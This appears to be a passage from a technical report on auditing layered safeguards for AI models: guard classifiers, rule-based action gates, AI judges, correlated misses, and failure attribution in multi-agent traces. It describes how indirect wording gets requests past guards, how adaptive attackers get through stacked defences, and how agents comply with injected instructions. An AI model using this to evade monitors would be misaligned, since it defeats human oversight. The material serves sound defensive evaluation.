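On the blunt versions, the model answered about 2% of requests. Llama Guard 3 flagged half of those and 95% of the rest, so its recall was 0.02 × 0.50 + 0.98 × 0.95, or 94%. But the model had already refused about 603 of the roughly 609 flagged requests in all eight attempts, so the guard's flags made a difference for about six requests out of 647. The 50% figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 12 requests. Whatever its exact value, the overall recall would be misleading because it mostly reflects requests the model refused anyway.

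The guard's catches on requests the model would refuse anyway still matter to an auditor who cares what happens when a layer fails, so Karne's claim that they add nothing is too strong. If someone gets around the model's refusals, these overlapping blocks matter a great deal, as they would at company D. Eight refusals also don't prove that the model would refuse a ninth attempt. Recall on answered requests measures what the guard adds to the model as it behaves today. Ordinary recall is closer to what the guard would catch if the model stopped refusing, provided the test requests resemble those an attacker would then send.

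The pattern seems to come from a cue that the model and the monitors share, which also matters for joint miss rates. Karne tested one guard, Qwen3Guard, by changing its activations without changing the request's text. He took indirect requests that the model answers and shifted the guard's activations by the average difference between those for blunt and indirect versions. This raised the share of requests the guard flagged from 26% to 100%. A random change of the same size had almost no effect, while a change computed only from harmless requests raised the share to 96%. The guard evidently treats bluntness itself as a sign of harm, at least in part. Karne calls the experiment consistent with that explanation, not proof of it, because it covers one guard and one kind of change.

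### Retraining and its false alarms

Karne also retrained Qwen3Guard on 450 of the requests and tested it on the other 197. The model had answered 105 of those 197 when they were worded indirectly. The table gives the guard's recall on those 105 and its false alarm rates on two kinds of harmless requests, those worded indirectly and those containing an alarming word, such as a question about how to "kill" a computer process.

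| Training data | Recall on answered requests | False alarms, indirect wording | False alarms, alarming words |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the original guard) | 24% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| Harmful requests in their original wording, with ordinary harmless prompts | 42% | 0.2% | 13.7% |
| Harmful requests in all three versions, with ordinary harmless prompts | 98% | 16.1% | 11.2% |
| Harmful and harmless requests, both in all three versions | 89% | 1.1% | 9.4% |
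| The same, with added harmless requests containing alarming words and a penalty for changing scores on harmless text | 88% | 1.1% | 4.8% |

Training on all three versions of the harmful requests nearly closed the gap, but only the harmful examples used indirect wording, so the guard learned to treat it as a sign of harm. Adding harmless requests in the same three versions to the training data mostly fixed this. False positives triggered by alarming words were harder to remove, and the best retrained guard still had twelve times as many as the original.

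A more obvious remedy failed. Karne expanded the training data in the table's second row with 1,350 harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, taken from a benchmark for excessive refusals. Recall on the answered requests fell to 4%, far below the untrained guard's. The added requests were mostly indirect, so the guard learned to classify indirect requests as safe.

Karne reset the threshold after each round of training so that every version still flagged 1% of the ordinary prompts used for calibration. An auditor who checked false alarms only on those prompts would have missed both problems. Similarly, an action gate that a company retrains after an incident may keep the same overall false alarm rate while it begins to block one kind of legitimate work.

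### Testing with safeguards off and on

Both studies compare a protected system with the unprotected model. Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025), in *AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations*, ask developers to publish both results. A pre-mitigation test uses a model with no safety measures, which refuses nothing. It estimates the harm someone could do after getting past every safeguard or stealing the model's weights. A post-mitigation test checks whether the model's refusal training and any filters stop harmful requests.

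The two tests lead to different decisions. If the unprotected model has dangerous abilities and the protected one refuses reliably, a developer may be able to offer the protected model as an online service but should not release the weights. If the unprotected model lacks dangerous abilities and the protected one rarely refuses, release may be acceptable, but the results show that the safeguards would be inadequate for a more capable successor.

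*Mind the Mitigation Gap*, published by the research organisation FAR.AI in July 2025, makes a shorter version of the argument and includes a small demonstration on four models. The researchers had no access to unprotected models, so they used multiple-choice questions on hazardous chemistry as a stand-in for dangerous ability. OpenAI's o1 and GPT-4o answered 70% to 75% correctly, well ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro. When the researchers turned the questions into openly dangerous requests, GPT-4o complied with half, and the other three with fewer than 15%. The knowledge test alone would have grouped o1 with GPT-4o, and the compliance test alone would have grouped it with the two less knowledgeable models. The researchers chose their cut-offs for illustration, so the results don't establish how dangerous any of the four was.

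Their survey of company practice is now dated. At the time, OpenAI's report on o1 covered both kinds of test, Anthropic's reports on Claude 3 and 3.5 covered only capabilities before mitigation, and Google's report on Gemini 1.5 covered only the protected model.

Even if a developer publishes results both with and without safeguards, they don't show how much each layer contributes. At each of the four companies, a model with no safeguards would answer all 1,000 requests and the full system answers ten, so all four would publish the same two figures. An auditor still has to test each layer without the other.

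### What the 2026 system cards report

A system card is the report on safety and capabilities that a developer publishes with a new model. The cards from 2026 contain many more tests with safeguards off than the 2025 survey found, but "off" has several meanings.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports its main safety tests on the model without system-level safeguards, so refusal training stays in place but the surrounding classifiers are absent. In the section on jailbreaks (prompts written to get around refusal training), OpenAI acknowledges that it measures only one layer. OpenAI also ran its self-harm and violence tests with a safeguard that combines warning signs from several conversations, and its tests for users under 18 with the protections for that age group switched on. Readers can tell what the guards add only for the tests that OpenAI ran both with and without them.

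The announcement of the same model does not make clear whether the model was tested with safeguards on. OpenAI reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, went beyond its authorised target in 48% of cases "without production safeguards", and that GPT-6 Astra did so in none, but it states the condition only for Sol. If both models were tested without safeguards, the difference comes from the models themselves. If Astra had its safeguards on, some of the difference could come from them.

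Anthropic released one set of weights in two forms. Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, has additional safeguards for biology and cybersecurity, and Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users, has looser ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the pair reports cybersecurity capability results only for Mythos with its safeguards off. In one test, Mythos built working exploits for an old version of the Firefox browser in 245 of 250 attempts. Anthropic gives no matching score for Fable, explaining that Fable's classifiers fired consistently in all the capability tests and that most interfaces then pass the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. It therefore treats Fable's performance on these tasks as nearly identical to Opus 4.8's.

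This inference is reasonable for the tests themselves, but a real attacker would try to keep the classifiers from firing. Anthropic addresses that possibility by citing an exercise in which testers from Trajectory Labs spent about 74 hours attacking Fable's safeguards. They sent more than 6,500 requests and never obtained a complete working exploit from Fable alone. Readers get a capability score with safeguards off and an account of attempted break-ins with safeguards on, so they can't calculate the safeguards' effect by subtracting one from the other.

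A request that falls back to an older model also doesn't fit the guard-share formula. The guard has intervened, but the user gets a response from Opus 4.8, which may be an answer or a refusal. An auditor who searched the responses for a fixed block message would miss the intervention, so the log has to record which model responded.

### Models trained not to refuse

Developers often test dangerous abilities on a "helpful-only" version of a model, which is trained to follow instructions but not to refuse harmful ones, because refusals would make the model look less capable than it is. Anthropic took several of its biology and chemistry scores from a helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 for this reason.

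A helpful-only version shows roughly what the released model could do if an attacker got past its refusals. Anthropic reported that the helpful-only version of Claude Opus 5 was far from able to run an online influence campaign by itself, and that the fully trained model refused to try. Together, these results show that limited ability was an obstacle as well as the refusals. The helpful-only version of Mythos 5.1 did score in the range that Anthropic's influence-campaign test associates with a higher level of risk, but Anthropic called that result inconclusive, partly because the test used simulated targets instead of people.

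But a helpful-only version differs from the released model in more than its refusals. Anthropic's came from an earlier point in training. It still refused or underperformed on a small fraction of harmful biology tasks, so its scores may slightly understate the model's abilities, although Anthropic believes the effect is too small to change its conclusions. Human testers also found that it presented guesses as figures and overstated what its designs could do, and Anthropic says these faults may be more pronounced in the helpful-only version than in the released model. Testing a helpful-only version also can't show how often the released model refuses, or how well a guard would classify the released model's answers.

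### Safe because the agent failed

An agent can also cause no harm in a test even though no safeguard worked. Suppose a criminal hides an instruction to forward passwords in an email, and an agent asked to summarize the inbox can't work out how to open the inbox. No passwords leak, but the agent didn't refuse and no guard blocked it. *AgentAudit* (Nag, Sachita and colleagues, 2026) calls this "safe by incompetence" and separates it from cases in which the agent recognises a malicious instruction and declines. The paper's program reads the trace of a finished task, scores each stage, and assigns the agent's behaviour to one of four classes: these two, unsafe compliance, and partial success.

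The researchers ran five models on nine tasks and published classes for four of them. Llama 3.3 70B fell into the incompetent class on five tasks and complied unsafely on two. Sarvam 105B was incompetent on two and complied unsafely on four. A test that recorded only whether each agent finished its task properly would treat the two models as similar, but they need different fixes. Sarvam needs better resistance to malicious instructions. Llama's good outcomes may disappear when its developer releases a more capable version, because the new agent will be able to open the inbox.

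The labels are not very reliable. Each model attempted each task only once, and the judge, Claude Sonnet 5, was also one of the models tested. On trip planning, a control task with no attack, the judge labelled GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 5 unsafely compliant, and Llama received one of its five "incompetent" labels. On the email task, Claude Sonnet 5 received both a trust score of 91 out of 100 and an unsafe compliance label.

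Control tasks are still the best way to detect incompetence. Llama scored only 17 out of 100 on the trip task, which makes it more plausible that inability also explains some of its harmless results under attack. An auditor could ask the storage agent to delete a disposable test database before testing whether it refuses to delete the live one. If it can't delete the test database, its failure to delete the live one isn't evidence of caution.

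### Removing a layer from a live system

Outside auditors can rarely remove every layer. Zhang and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 through Anthropic's public interface, where a filter returned empty responses to 82% to 93% of the requests in one set, whichever defence the researchers had added. Their method counts empty responses as refusals. Their "no defence" condition on hosted models still included the vendor's own defence, which is one reason they ran their main comparisons on models they could host themselves. Results on hosted models also drifted by up to 10 points between rounds of testing.

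The layers of a live system can also depend on one another. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, for example, refuses more readily once the system has flagged a user. If an auditor switches off the component that flags users, the model refuses less readily too, so the component's measured effect includes some of the model's own refusals. A test of the model alone misses the extra refusals that a flag would have triggered.

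People also change their requests in response to safeguards. In one of Anthropic's internal tests, an automated attacker can make up to 400 calls to the protected model, learns when the guard has blocked it, and can return to an earlier point to try something else. A test with a fixed set of requests doesn't capture this adaptation. Without the guard, the attacker would have no blocks to learn from and would send different requests. The requests that a guard blocks in live use therefore depend partly on the guard itself.

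Results also depend on the mix of requests. Zhang and colleagues' guard had a share of 0% on images and 41% to 45% on disguised text, so its share in live use would depend on how many attackers use each. OpenAI built many of its test sets from conversations that earlier models had handled badly, and warns that the error rates do not represent average traffic.

A company can get closer to live conditions by taking a sample of the requests its guard blocked and running them through the model, with no tools connected and no user receiving the answers. This shows how many of the blocked requests the model would have answered. It can't measure the guard's recall on answered requests, because that also requires finding the harmful requests that the guard let through and the model answered, which neither layer flagged.

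## Experiments on whether layers fail together

Harmful cases cause damage when every layer misses them, and these cases are also the hardest to find because no layer flags them. The usual argument for stacking safeguards estimates how common they are by multiplying the layers' miss rates. If two layers each miss 10% of harmful cases, together they should miss only 1%. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives an example of ten techniques that each fail one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all ten techniques fail together one time in ten billion. If the techniques all fail in the same situations, they fail together one time in ten, so using all ten is no safer than using one.

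The argument therefore works only if a miss by one layer doesn't make a miss by another more likely. For two layers with miss rates p₁ and p₂, the joint miss rate (the share of harmful cases that both miss) is:

joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here ρ is the correlation between the two layers' misses. It is zero if the misses are independent, positive if the layers tend to miss the same cases, and negative if each tends to catch what the other misses. For two layers that each miss 10%, the joint miss rate is 1% + 9% × ρ, so a correlation of 0.1 raises it from 1% to 1.9%. The same correlation increases the joint miss rate by a larger factor when the layers are better. If each layer misses 1%, a correlation of 0.1 makes the joint miss rate about 11 times the 0.01% expected from independent misses, although it is still only about 0.1%.

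### Programs written independently

Software engineers tested the same assumption in the 1980s. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program without consulting each other, and the system runs every version and takes the majority's answer. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes a test of 27 versions of a missile-defence program written by students at two universities. Knight and Leveson ran each version on a million random tests. Six versions never failed, and 23, including those six, succeeded on more than 99.9% of the tests. But several versions failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some tests eight failed at once.

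In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with 48 versions written by AI agents. At least two versions failed together on 429 of the million tests, compared with about 115 expected if failures were independent. Many of these shared failures occurred where the specification was difficult or ambiguous. Voting still helped a great deal, since the average single version failed 387 tests and the average group of three failed 131. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Campos (2026) tested twelve models on 224 programming problems. Groups of three or five versions achieved a little over 40% of the reliability gain expected if failures were independent, and less than 30% if one model wrote every version.

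Any one layer in a stack of safeguards can block on its own, so the stack is more like a set of bug-finding methods than a system that decides by vote. Littlewood, Popov and colleagues, in *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, found that the value of combining such methods depends on how their misses are related as well as how good each method is.

### Rules and AI judges on the same actions

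Yang tested the assumption on action gates by having every layer judge all 1,119 written agent actions. The rule layer has 174 text patterns that match risky commands. The four model judges are Claude Haiku, Claude Sonnet and Claude Opus from Anthropic, and GPT-5.5 from OpenAI. Miss rates are shares of the 560 actions that a gate should block. Nobody adapted the actions to get past the layers, so the results don't show how the stack would perform against a determined attacker.

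| | Rules and Claude Opus | Claude Haiku and Claude Opus |
|---|---|---|
| Miss rates alone | 13.4% and 10.5% | 10.5% and 10.5% |
| Joint miss rate if independent | 1.4% (about 8 actions) | 1.1% (about 6 actions) |
| Measured joint miss rate | 1.3% (7 actions) | 5.2% (29 actions) |
| Correlation between misses | −0.02 | 0.43 |
| Multiplication-equivalent layers | 2.06 | 1.32 |
| Floor | 1.06 | 1.00 |

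Multiplication works well for the rules and Opus, but the two judges together miss nearly five times as many actions as it predicts. Yang converts such results into a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers":

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) / ln(g)

Here g is the geometric mean of the layers' miss rates, which for two layers is √(p₁p₂). The result is the number of independent layers, each with miss rate g, that would produce the measured joint miss rate. For Haiku and Opus, the result is ln(29/560) / ln(59/560), or 1.32. For the rules and Opus, g is 0.119, so the result is ln(7/560) / ln(0.119), or 2.06. A value slightly above 2 means the two layers missed slightly fewer actions together than independence predicts, though here the difference could easily be chance.

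The lowest possible value, or floor, occurs when the less accurate layer misses everything that the more accurate one misses. The joint miss rate then equals the lower of the two miss rates, so the floor is ln(lower miss rate) / ln(g). The floor is exactly 1 for two equally accurate layers but much higher for unequal ones. Yang also tested a blocklist of 50 patterns that misses 86% of the harmful actions. Paired with any of the judges, it gives a score of at least 1.91, close to the value for independent layers, but the floor for these pairs is at least 1.83. The score would therefore be almost as high even if the blocklist missed everything the judge missed.

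The same contrast appeared across all the pairs. Any two judges were equivalent to between 1.2 and 1.6 layers, and the rules with any one judge to between 1.8 and 2.1. All four judges together were equivalent to fewer than two. Judges from different companies did little better than judges from the same one. For example, GPT-5.5 and a judge from DeepSeek were equivalent to only 1.26 layers. An auditor shouldn't assume that a model from a second company adds an independent check, although Campos found that mixing models helped somewhat when the models were writing code.

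Yang found no correlation between the rules and the judges, but this does not prove that they are independent. Yang set a statistical test for independence before collecting most of the judges' verdicts. For three of the four pairs of rules and judge, the data were too sparse to pass the test even if the measured association had been exactly zero. All four pairs passed a looser test, but so did a pair of judges whose misses clearly overlapped.

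A layer that fails independently of the others can still be of little use. The rules missed about 6% of the harmful actions in the two sets that their developers had used to improve them, but 53% in the remaining set, which mostly covers cloud systems and other infrastructure. Yang also tested the layers on another research team's benchmark, where every layer missed most cases. On that benchmark, the failures of each pair of rules and judge were only about midway between complete overlap and independence.

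### What a new layer adds

Companies usually report each gate's accuracy on its own. To find out what a layer adds, Yang formed the four possible stacks of three judges and counted the harmful actions that each stack missed but the new layer caught. The four stacks missed 98 in total, with some actions counted more than once.

| Layer added to three judges | Miss rate alone | Missed actions it caught, of 98 |
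|---|---|---|
| Rules | 13.9% | 86 |
| Rules with an extra set for cloud systems | 11.1% | 86 |
| Fourth judge (average miss rate) | 13.3% | 22 |
| Blocklist of 50 patterns | 85.7% | 9 |

The rules and the fourth judge have nearly the same miss rate alone, but the rules caught about four times as many of the actions that the other judges missed. Adding more cloud rules cut the rule layer's own miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1% but didn't improve the full stack, because the three judges had already caught every action that the new rules caught. A company could accurately report that improvement even though customers with the full stack would be no safer.

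The extra rules could still help if a judge failed or an attacker learned to fool the judges. The result is based on one set of rules and fewer than twenty newly caught actions. Accuracy also matters, as the poor result for the blocklist shows. An auditor needs to know how accurate the layer is on the relevant kind of action and whether it catches what the other layers miss.

### Counting referrals to a person

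The layers in this study could allow an action, warn about it, block it or refer it to a person for review. GPT-5.5 referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions, while the other layers referred between 2 and 17 each. Yang had no human reviewers, so Yang calculated every result twice, counting referrals as catches and then as misses. The table of what new layers add counts referrals as misses and the table of the two pairs counts them as catches, so the rules' miss rate is 13.9% in the first and 13.4% in the second.

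Whether referrals count as catches or misses matters most for GPT-5.5. If they count as catches, it missed 8 of 560 actions (1.4%) and was by far the most accurate judge, but if they count as misses, it missed 55 (9.8%) and was close to Opus. The true miss rate depends on what share h of the referred actions human reviewers catch, and equals (8 + 47 × (1 − h)) / 560. Testers in Anthropic's study of permission prompts caught 13.6% of dangerous commands, and at that rate GPT-5.5's miss rate would be 8.7%. Reviewers who receive only a few referrals, each with a warning attached, might do much better.

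Yang reports that this choice reversed five conclusions, each time in favour of the judge that referred the most:

- GPT-5.5 went from the most accurate judge to an ordinary one.
- Its misses went from weakly correlated with the other judges' to about as correlated as theirs were with each other.
- The number of actions that it caught and the other three judges all missed fell from 21 to 13.
- The apparent benefit of pairing it with another company's model halved.
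- On the largest set of actions, stacks of rules and a judge significantly outperformed stacks of two judges in 6 of 12 comparisons if referrals were catches, and in all 12 if they were misses.

Some of these are changes of degree rather than reversals, but a company could make a cautious judge look excellent by assuming that reviewers catch every failure it refers to them. Unless there is good evidence of what the reviewers catch, an auditor can avoid this by reporting referrals separately and calculating the stack's miss rate twice, once counting referrals as catches and once as misses.

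### Safeguards that face an attacker

Alotaibi, Jabbar and colleagues (2026), in *Layered LLM Defenses as an Ensemble*, later revised as *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, tested seven safeguards against an automated attacker that adapts to them. The safeguards surrounded Vicuna-7B, a small open-weight model that is easy to attack, and included filters, detectors that read the model's activations, and a guard model. The attacker tried 100 harmful requests, and the researchers repeated the main experiment three times. They distinguished three quantities that people often confuse:

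- whether the attacker succeeds on the same harmful requests when it works against each safeguard separately;
- whether two safeguards fail on exactly the same input;
- how often the attacker gets through the assembled stack.

For separate attacks, the correlations ranged from 0.49 to 0.65 across the fifteen pairs that exclude the guard model. Two independent runs against the bare model, with no safeguard, had a similar average correlation of 0.62, because the same requests tended to succeed each time. The highest correlation for any pair of safeguards exceeded this baseline by only 0.026, while the three estimates of the baseline differed by up to 0.094.

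The researchers found no evidence that any two safeguards fail together more than two attacks on an unprotected model succeed together. They don't conclude that the safeguards are independent, since most of the correlations are far from zero. The first version of the paper reported correlations of 0.30 to 0.75 without comparing them to an unprotected model. That version also had a flaw that could make the attacker repeat the same search against two different safeguards, which would make their failures look more alike than they were.

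Testing safeguards on identical inputs can also be misleading because it doesn't show whether a safeguard changes the outcome. Of 800 inputs from the attacker, two safeguards blocked none and two others blocked 7 and 30. The two that blocked none had a correlation of 1, but only because both passed along whatever the model wrote. Alotaibi and colleagues recommend running the unprotected model on the same inputs for comparison. When they repeated the test on Llama-2-7b-chat, which refuses more readily, one detector blocked 514 of 800 inputs but barely changed the outcomes, because most of those attacks would have failed anyway.

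The assembled stack did worse than predicted from separate tests of each safeguard. Without the guard model, which did most of the blocking, the attacker got through the other six safeguards on 57% of attempts. The prediction was 47%, the share of requests on which all six had failed separately. The best of the six let through 65% on its own, so stacking them lowered the attacker's success rate by 8 percentage points instead of the predicted 18.

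Alotaibi and colleagues attribute the gap to interactions between the safeguards, but chance variation between runs may explain much of it. Against the bare model, the attacker succeeded on 74% of requests, with a correlation of 0.62 between runs. By the two-layer formula, two runs would both succeed on 67% of requests (0.74² + 0.62 × 0.74 × 0.26). An auditor who combined two such runs would therefore report a 7-point improvement even though no safeguard had been added. The gaps for the researchers' four pairs of safeguards were similar, at 7 to 9 points. Whatever the cause, predictions from separate attacks overstated how well the stack worked.

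The results for harmless requests, which involved no attacker, are stronger evidence of interactions. When each of the seven safeguards was tested alone, 60 of 100 harmless requests were refused by at least one of them. The full stack refused 83, including 23 that every safeguard had allowed on its own. Two of the safeguards change how the model generates its answer, so they can alter what the other safeguards receive. The two-layer formula can't predict the extra refusals, because it assumes that each layer gives the same verdict in the stack as it does alone.

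### Hard cases and shared mechanisms

Two layers may miss the same case because they share a flaw, such as relying on the same words, or because the case is hard for any layer to recognise. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, explains a result that Eckhardt and Lee published in 1985. Let m₁(x) and m₂(x) be the chances that each layer misses case x. If nothing but the case itself links their failures, the joint miss rate is:

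joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + Cov(m₁, m₂)

The covariance is positive whenever cases that are hard for one layer also tend to be hard for the other. Suppose a tenth of harmful actions are hard, each of two judges misses 71% of those and about 4% of the rest, and their misses are otherwise independent. Each judge then misses 10.5% of harmful actions overall, and both miss 5.2%. These are the figures for Haiku and Opus, so difficulty alone could explain them, but so could a shared flaw.

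Separating the two explanations requires a measure of difficulty that doesn't depend on the layers' shared flaws. Yang measured each action's difficulty by how many of the other layers missed it. Difficulty explained between 32% and 62% of the judges' excess joint misses, depending on which layers were used for the measure and how referrals were counted. But the other layers were mostly judges too, so a flaw common to all of them would count as difficulty.

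Alotaibi and colleagues used the attacker's success rate against the unprotected model instead. That rate accounted for 71% of the average correlation with Vicuna but only 34% with Llama-2. The rest might come from the shared model, the construction of the requests, or errors by the AI that graded the answers. To isolate the effect of the shared model, they would have to change the model and keep the safeguards the same. Karne's experiment with blunt and indirect wording is closer to what an auditor needs, because it changed one suspected cue while keeping the aim of the request the same.

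The cause of shared misses affects what a company should do about them, though it does not change the joint miss rate on the cases tested. If two classifiers both rely on blunt wording, retraining one of them could help. If the agent's command identifies a database only by a string of digits, every classifier that reads only the command will struggle, and the company needs a layer with other information, such as a list of live databases. Ghanem reports that Littlewood and Miller showed that deliberately different methods can in principle miss the same cases less often than independent methods would, because cases that are hard for one method may be easy for another.

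### Why strong layers are harder to assess

Researchers can measure whether two layers miss the same cases only if both miss some. Alotaibi and colleagues' guard model let through only 3% of attacks, so a few requests could completely change its measured correlation with another layer. Even its correlation with itself ranged from 0.31 to 0.66 across repeated runs. On Llama-2, the full stack let through none of 300 attempts, which the researchers describe as finding no successful attack within their search budget. A different kind of attacker, with about a thirtieth as many tries, got past the same guard 19% of the time on Vicuna. An auditor therefore can't assume that the 3% figure, measured against one attacker, holds for others.

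Yang also had too few test cases to estimate the joint miss rate precisely. All five layers together missed 2 of the 560 harmful actions (0.4%), but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.04% to 1.3%. If two independent layers each miss 1% of harmful cases, they jointly miss one in 10,000. To show with 95% confidence that the joint miss rate is no higher than that, an auditor would need about 30,000 harmful test cases with no joint misses. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argued that experiments can't justify assuming independence for software with extremely low failure rates. They also thought that arguments from judgement were too weak to replace the experiments.

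### Training methods with the same weaknesses

The target model's refusals come from several training methods, which a developer might count as separate layers. Dung and Mai assessed seven alignment methods (ways to make a model behave as its developers intend) against seven conditions under which a method might fail. Three of the methods fit easily into current practice: training on human ratings, training on an AI's ratings, and using a weaker supervisor to train a stronger model. According to Dung and Mai, all three share five weaknesses. For example, each could fail if a model learns early in training to feign good behaviour, or if judging an answer is no easier than producing it.

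They consider two other methods more complementary. In debate, AI models argue opposing sides before a judge, which may expose a deceptive model. Representation engineering changes the model's internal activations and avoids several of debate's weaknesses, such as collusion between the debaters. But both could fail if the model generalizes from its training in dangerous ways. These ratings are the researchers' own judgements, not measurements, and in one case their table marks a method as free of a weakness that their text says it has. The ratings are a reason not to multiply the failure rates of training methods, but they aren't enough to calculate a joint failure rate.

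### What an auditor can certify

An auditor can certify a joint miss rate only for the cases and conditions tested. For the rules and Opus, the certificate could state that the pair missed 7 of 560 harmful actions, with a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5% to 2.6%. It could not state that the layers are independent, or that their joint miss rate is the 1.4% obtained by multiplying their separate miss rates. It should also name the model versions and thresholds, explain how referrals were counted, and describe any attacker, because these details can change the result considerably. In Yang's main test, Claude Sonnet 5 missed 95 of the 560 actions, while in a separate test the older Sonnet 4.6 missed only 21. The contrast between rules and judges appeared with both versions, but a certificate based on the older version's miss rate would have been wrong for the newer one.

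Without a joint test, an auditor can still put an upper limit on how often two layers both miss, because that rate can't exceed the better layer's own miss rate on the same cases. For Haiku and Opus, the limit is 10.5%, about twice the measured rate. *Modelling software design diversity*, by Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, describes a similar problem in software engineering, where diverse versions can be expected to improve reliability but it is difficult to establish by how much. The limit assumes that each layer gives the same verdict in the stack as it does alone. If some layers alter the model's answers, the auditor has to test the assembled stack on both harmless and harmful requests.

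A joint miss rate also doesn't show how much the result depends on one layer. The rules and Opus together missed only 1 of the 87 cloud and infrastructure actions, a lower rate than they had overall. But the rules alone missed 46 of those actions, and Opus caught 45 of the 46. If the company replaced Opus with a weaker judge, the rules would provide little protection against that kind of action, so the certificate should also give each layer's own miss rate for those actions.

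## Experiments on finding the failed step from records

A joint miss rate measures a stack's performance over many test cases, but after an incident an investigator usually has only one failed run and whatever records of it survive. Researchers have turned this problem into a standard task called failure attribution, mostly for systems in which several AI agents with different roles pass work to one another. The investigator, usually another language model, receives the trace of a failed run and must name the responsible agent and the decisive step.

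### Two meanings of "decisive"

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, call a mistaken action decisive if replacing it with a correct one would have made the run succeed. Their test leaves everything before the action unchanged and lets the later steps adjust. If several mistakes pass, the earliest is the decisive one. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, look for the earliest step at which failure becomes inevitable. On their definition, a mistake isn't decisive while another agent is still responsible for catching it.

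Suppose the company from the storage example divides the work among three agents. At step 2, a researcher agent wrongly reports that the database is unused. At step 4, a checker agent assigned to verify such reports approves it. At step 5, an operator agent that carries out approved deletions deletes the database. A correct report at step 2 would have saved the database, so the researcher is at fault under the repair test. But the checker could still have caught the error at step 4, so that step is the point of no return, and by that criterion the checker is at fault.

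Both errors are but-for causes, and both definitions use timing to select one. With layered safeguards, the repair test will tend to select the target model, because it makes its bad proposal before any gate checks it. The point of no return will tend to select the last safeguard that could have stopped the action, but neither result shows who breached a requirement.

Researchers don't always distinguish between the definitions. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) and *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) both test methods on a dataset called Who&When Pro, but *CoEvo-RSI* describes the target as the step where failure becomes unrecoverable, while *BLADE* uses the repair test. An investigator who reports a "decisive step" should state which definition applies.

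### The first benchmark and the value of full traces

Zhang, Yin and their co-authors built the first benchmark for the task, Who&When, from 184 failed runs by 127 teams of AI agents. The agents were trying to answer questions that require web browsing and other tools. Software had assembled most of the teams, but 58 of the runs came from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents. Three experts spent a total of about 84 hours labelling the runs, or 27 minutes per run. They were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels and discussed those until they agreed.

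Language models did much worse than the experts' eventual consensus. The best accuracy was 53.5% for identifying the agent and 14.2% for identifying the step, and on the hand-built team no method found the step more than 8.8% of the time. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) reports that randomly guessing the step would be right 19.1% of the time on the automatically assembled teams and 4.2% on the hand-built one, whose runs can exceed 100 steps. The early methods were therefore close to useless for finding the step, though they helped narrow down which agent was at fault.

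The task was difficult partly because Who&When's logs contain what each agent wrote but not what it read. Chen and colleagues studied the 184 failures and concluded that nobody could reliably identify the cause of at least 21% of them from outputs alone. They built a second benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failed runs of three systems. Each trace includes the full input to every step, the tool logs and the system's configuration, and comes with an environment for rerunning the system.

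Chen and colleagues then removed parts of the record. With full traces, an AI investigator that could search the files identified the right step in 30% of runs and the right agent in 66%. Without the inputs and the configuration data, those figures fell to 17% and 54%. The paper's headline gain of 76% is the relative rise in step accuracy, a difference of 13 percentage points. Removing only the inputs lowered step accuracy to 19%, and removing only the configuration data lowered it to 23%. Rerunning the system from suspected steps raised step accuracy from 30% to 33%.

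Experts sometimes disagreed even when they had full traces. Before they conferred, the experts who labelled TraceElephant had an agreement score of 0.72 on which agent failed and 0.64 on which step failed, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

### The best results of 2026

Methods improved quickly on these benchmarks. Liao and colleagues' method works backwards from the visible failure, lists up to four candidate errors, and has a language model judge whether fixing each one would have made the run succeed. In *ASCon*, Jiang, Ran and colleagues (2026) instead trained a dedicated model on labelled failures and tested it on TracerTraj, a collection of coding, mathematics and agent tasks.

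| Dataset | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, hand-built team | Liao and colleagues | 74% | 33% |
| Who&When, automatically assembled teams | Liao and colleagues | 67% | 50% |
| TraceElephant, with re-running | Chen and colleagues | 67% | 33% |
| TracerTraj | Jiang and colleagues | 81% | 63% |

The rows aren't comparable because the datasets differ in length, labels and definitions. Exact-match scores also understate how useful a method is to someone who will read the trace anyway. In *DeFA* (2026), one simple method found the exact step in 27% of Who&When runs but came within three steps of it in 61%. *DeFA* also notes that some runs in Who&When Pro have more than one acceptable answer.

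*BLADE* gives an example in which a program correctly computes that the two US presidential birthplaces farthest apart are Braintree and Honolulu, but an agent misreads the result as Honolulu and Quincy, and the error reaches the final answer. A map of which step used which earlier step links the wrong answer to the program, even though the program was right. Guo and colleagues tested their method for finding the failed step on 1,228 failed runs. Adding such a map had mixed effects on accuracy. Checking how each agent had used what it received added a further 2.4 to 3.4 percentage points in all four groups of runs where they tested it.

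Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found a problem with how researchers score these methods. They studied agents that serve simulated airline and retail customers, where success depends on the final state of a database. For each failed run, they searched for the earliest change to the database after which the correct actions could no longer produce the right result. They found such a change in only 66 of 596 failures. In the other 530, the agent had stopped or handed the customer to a person, and that step was labeled the "decisive step" by convention.

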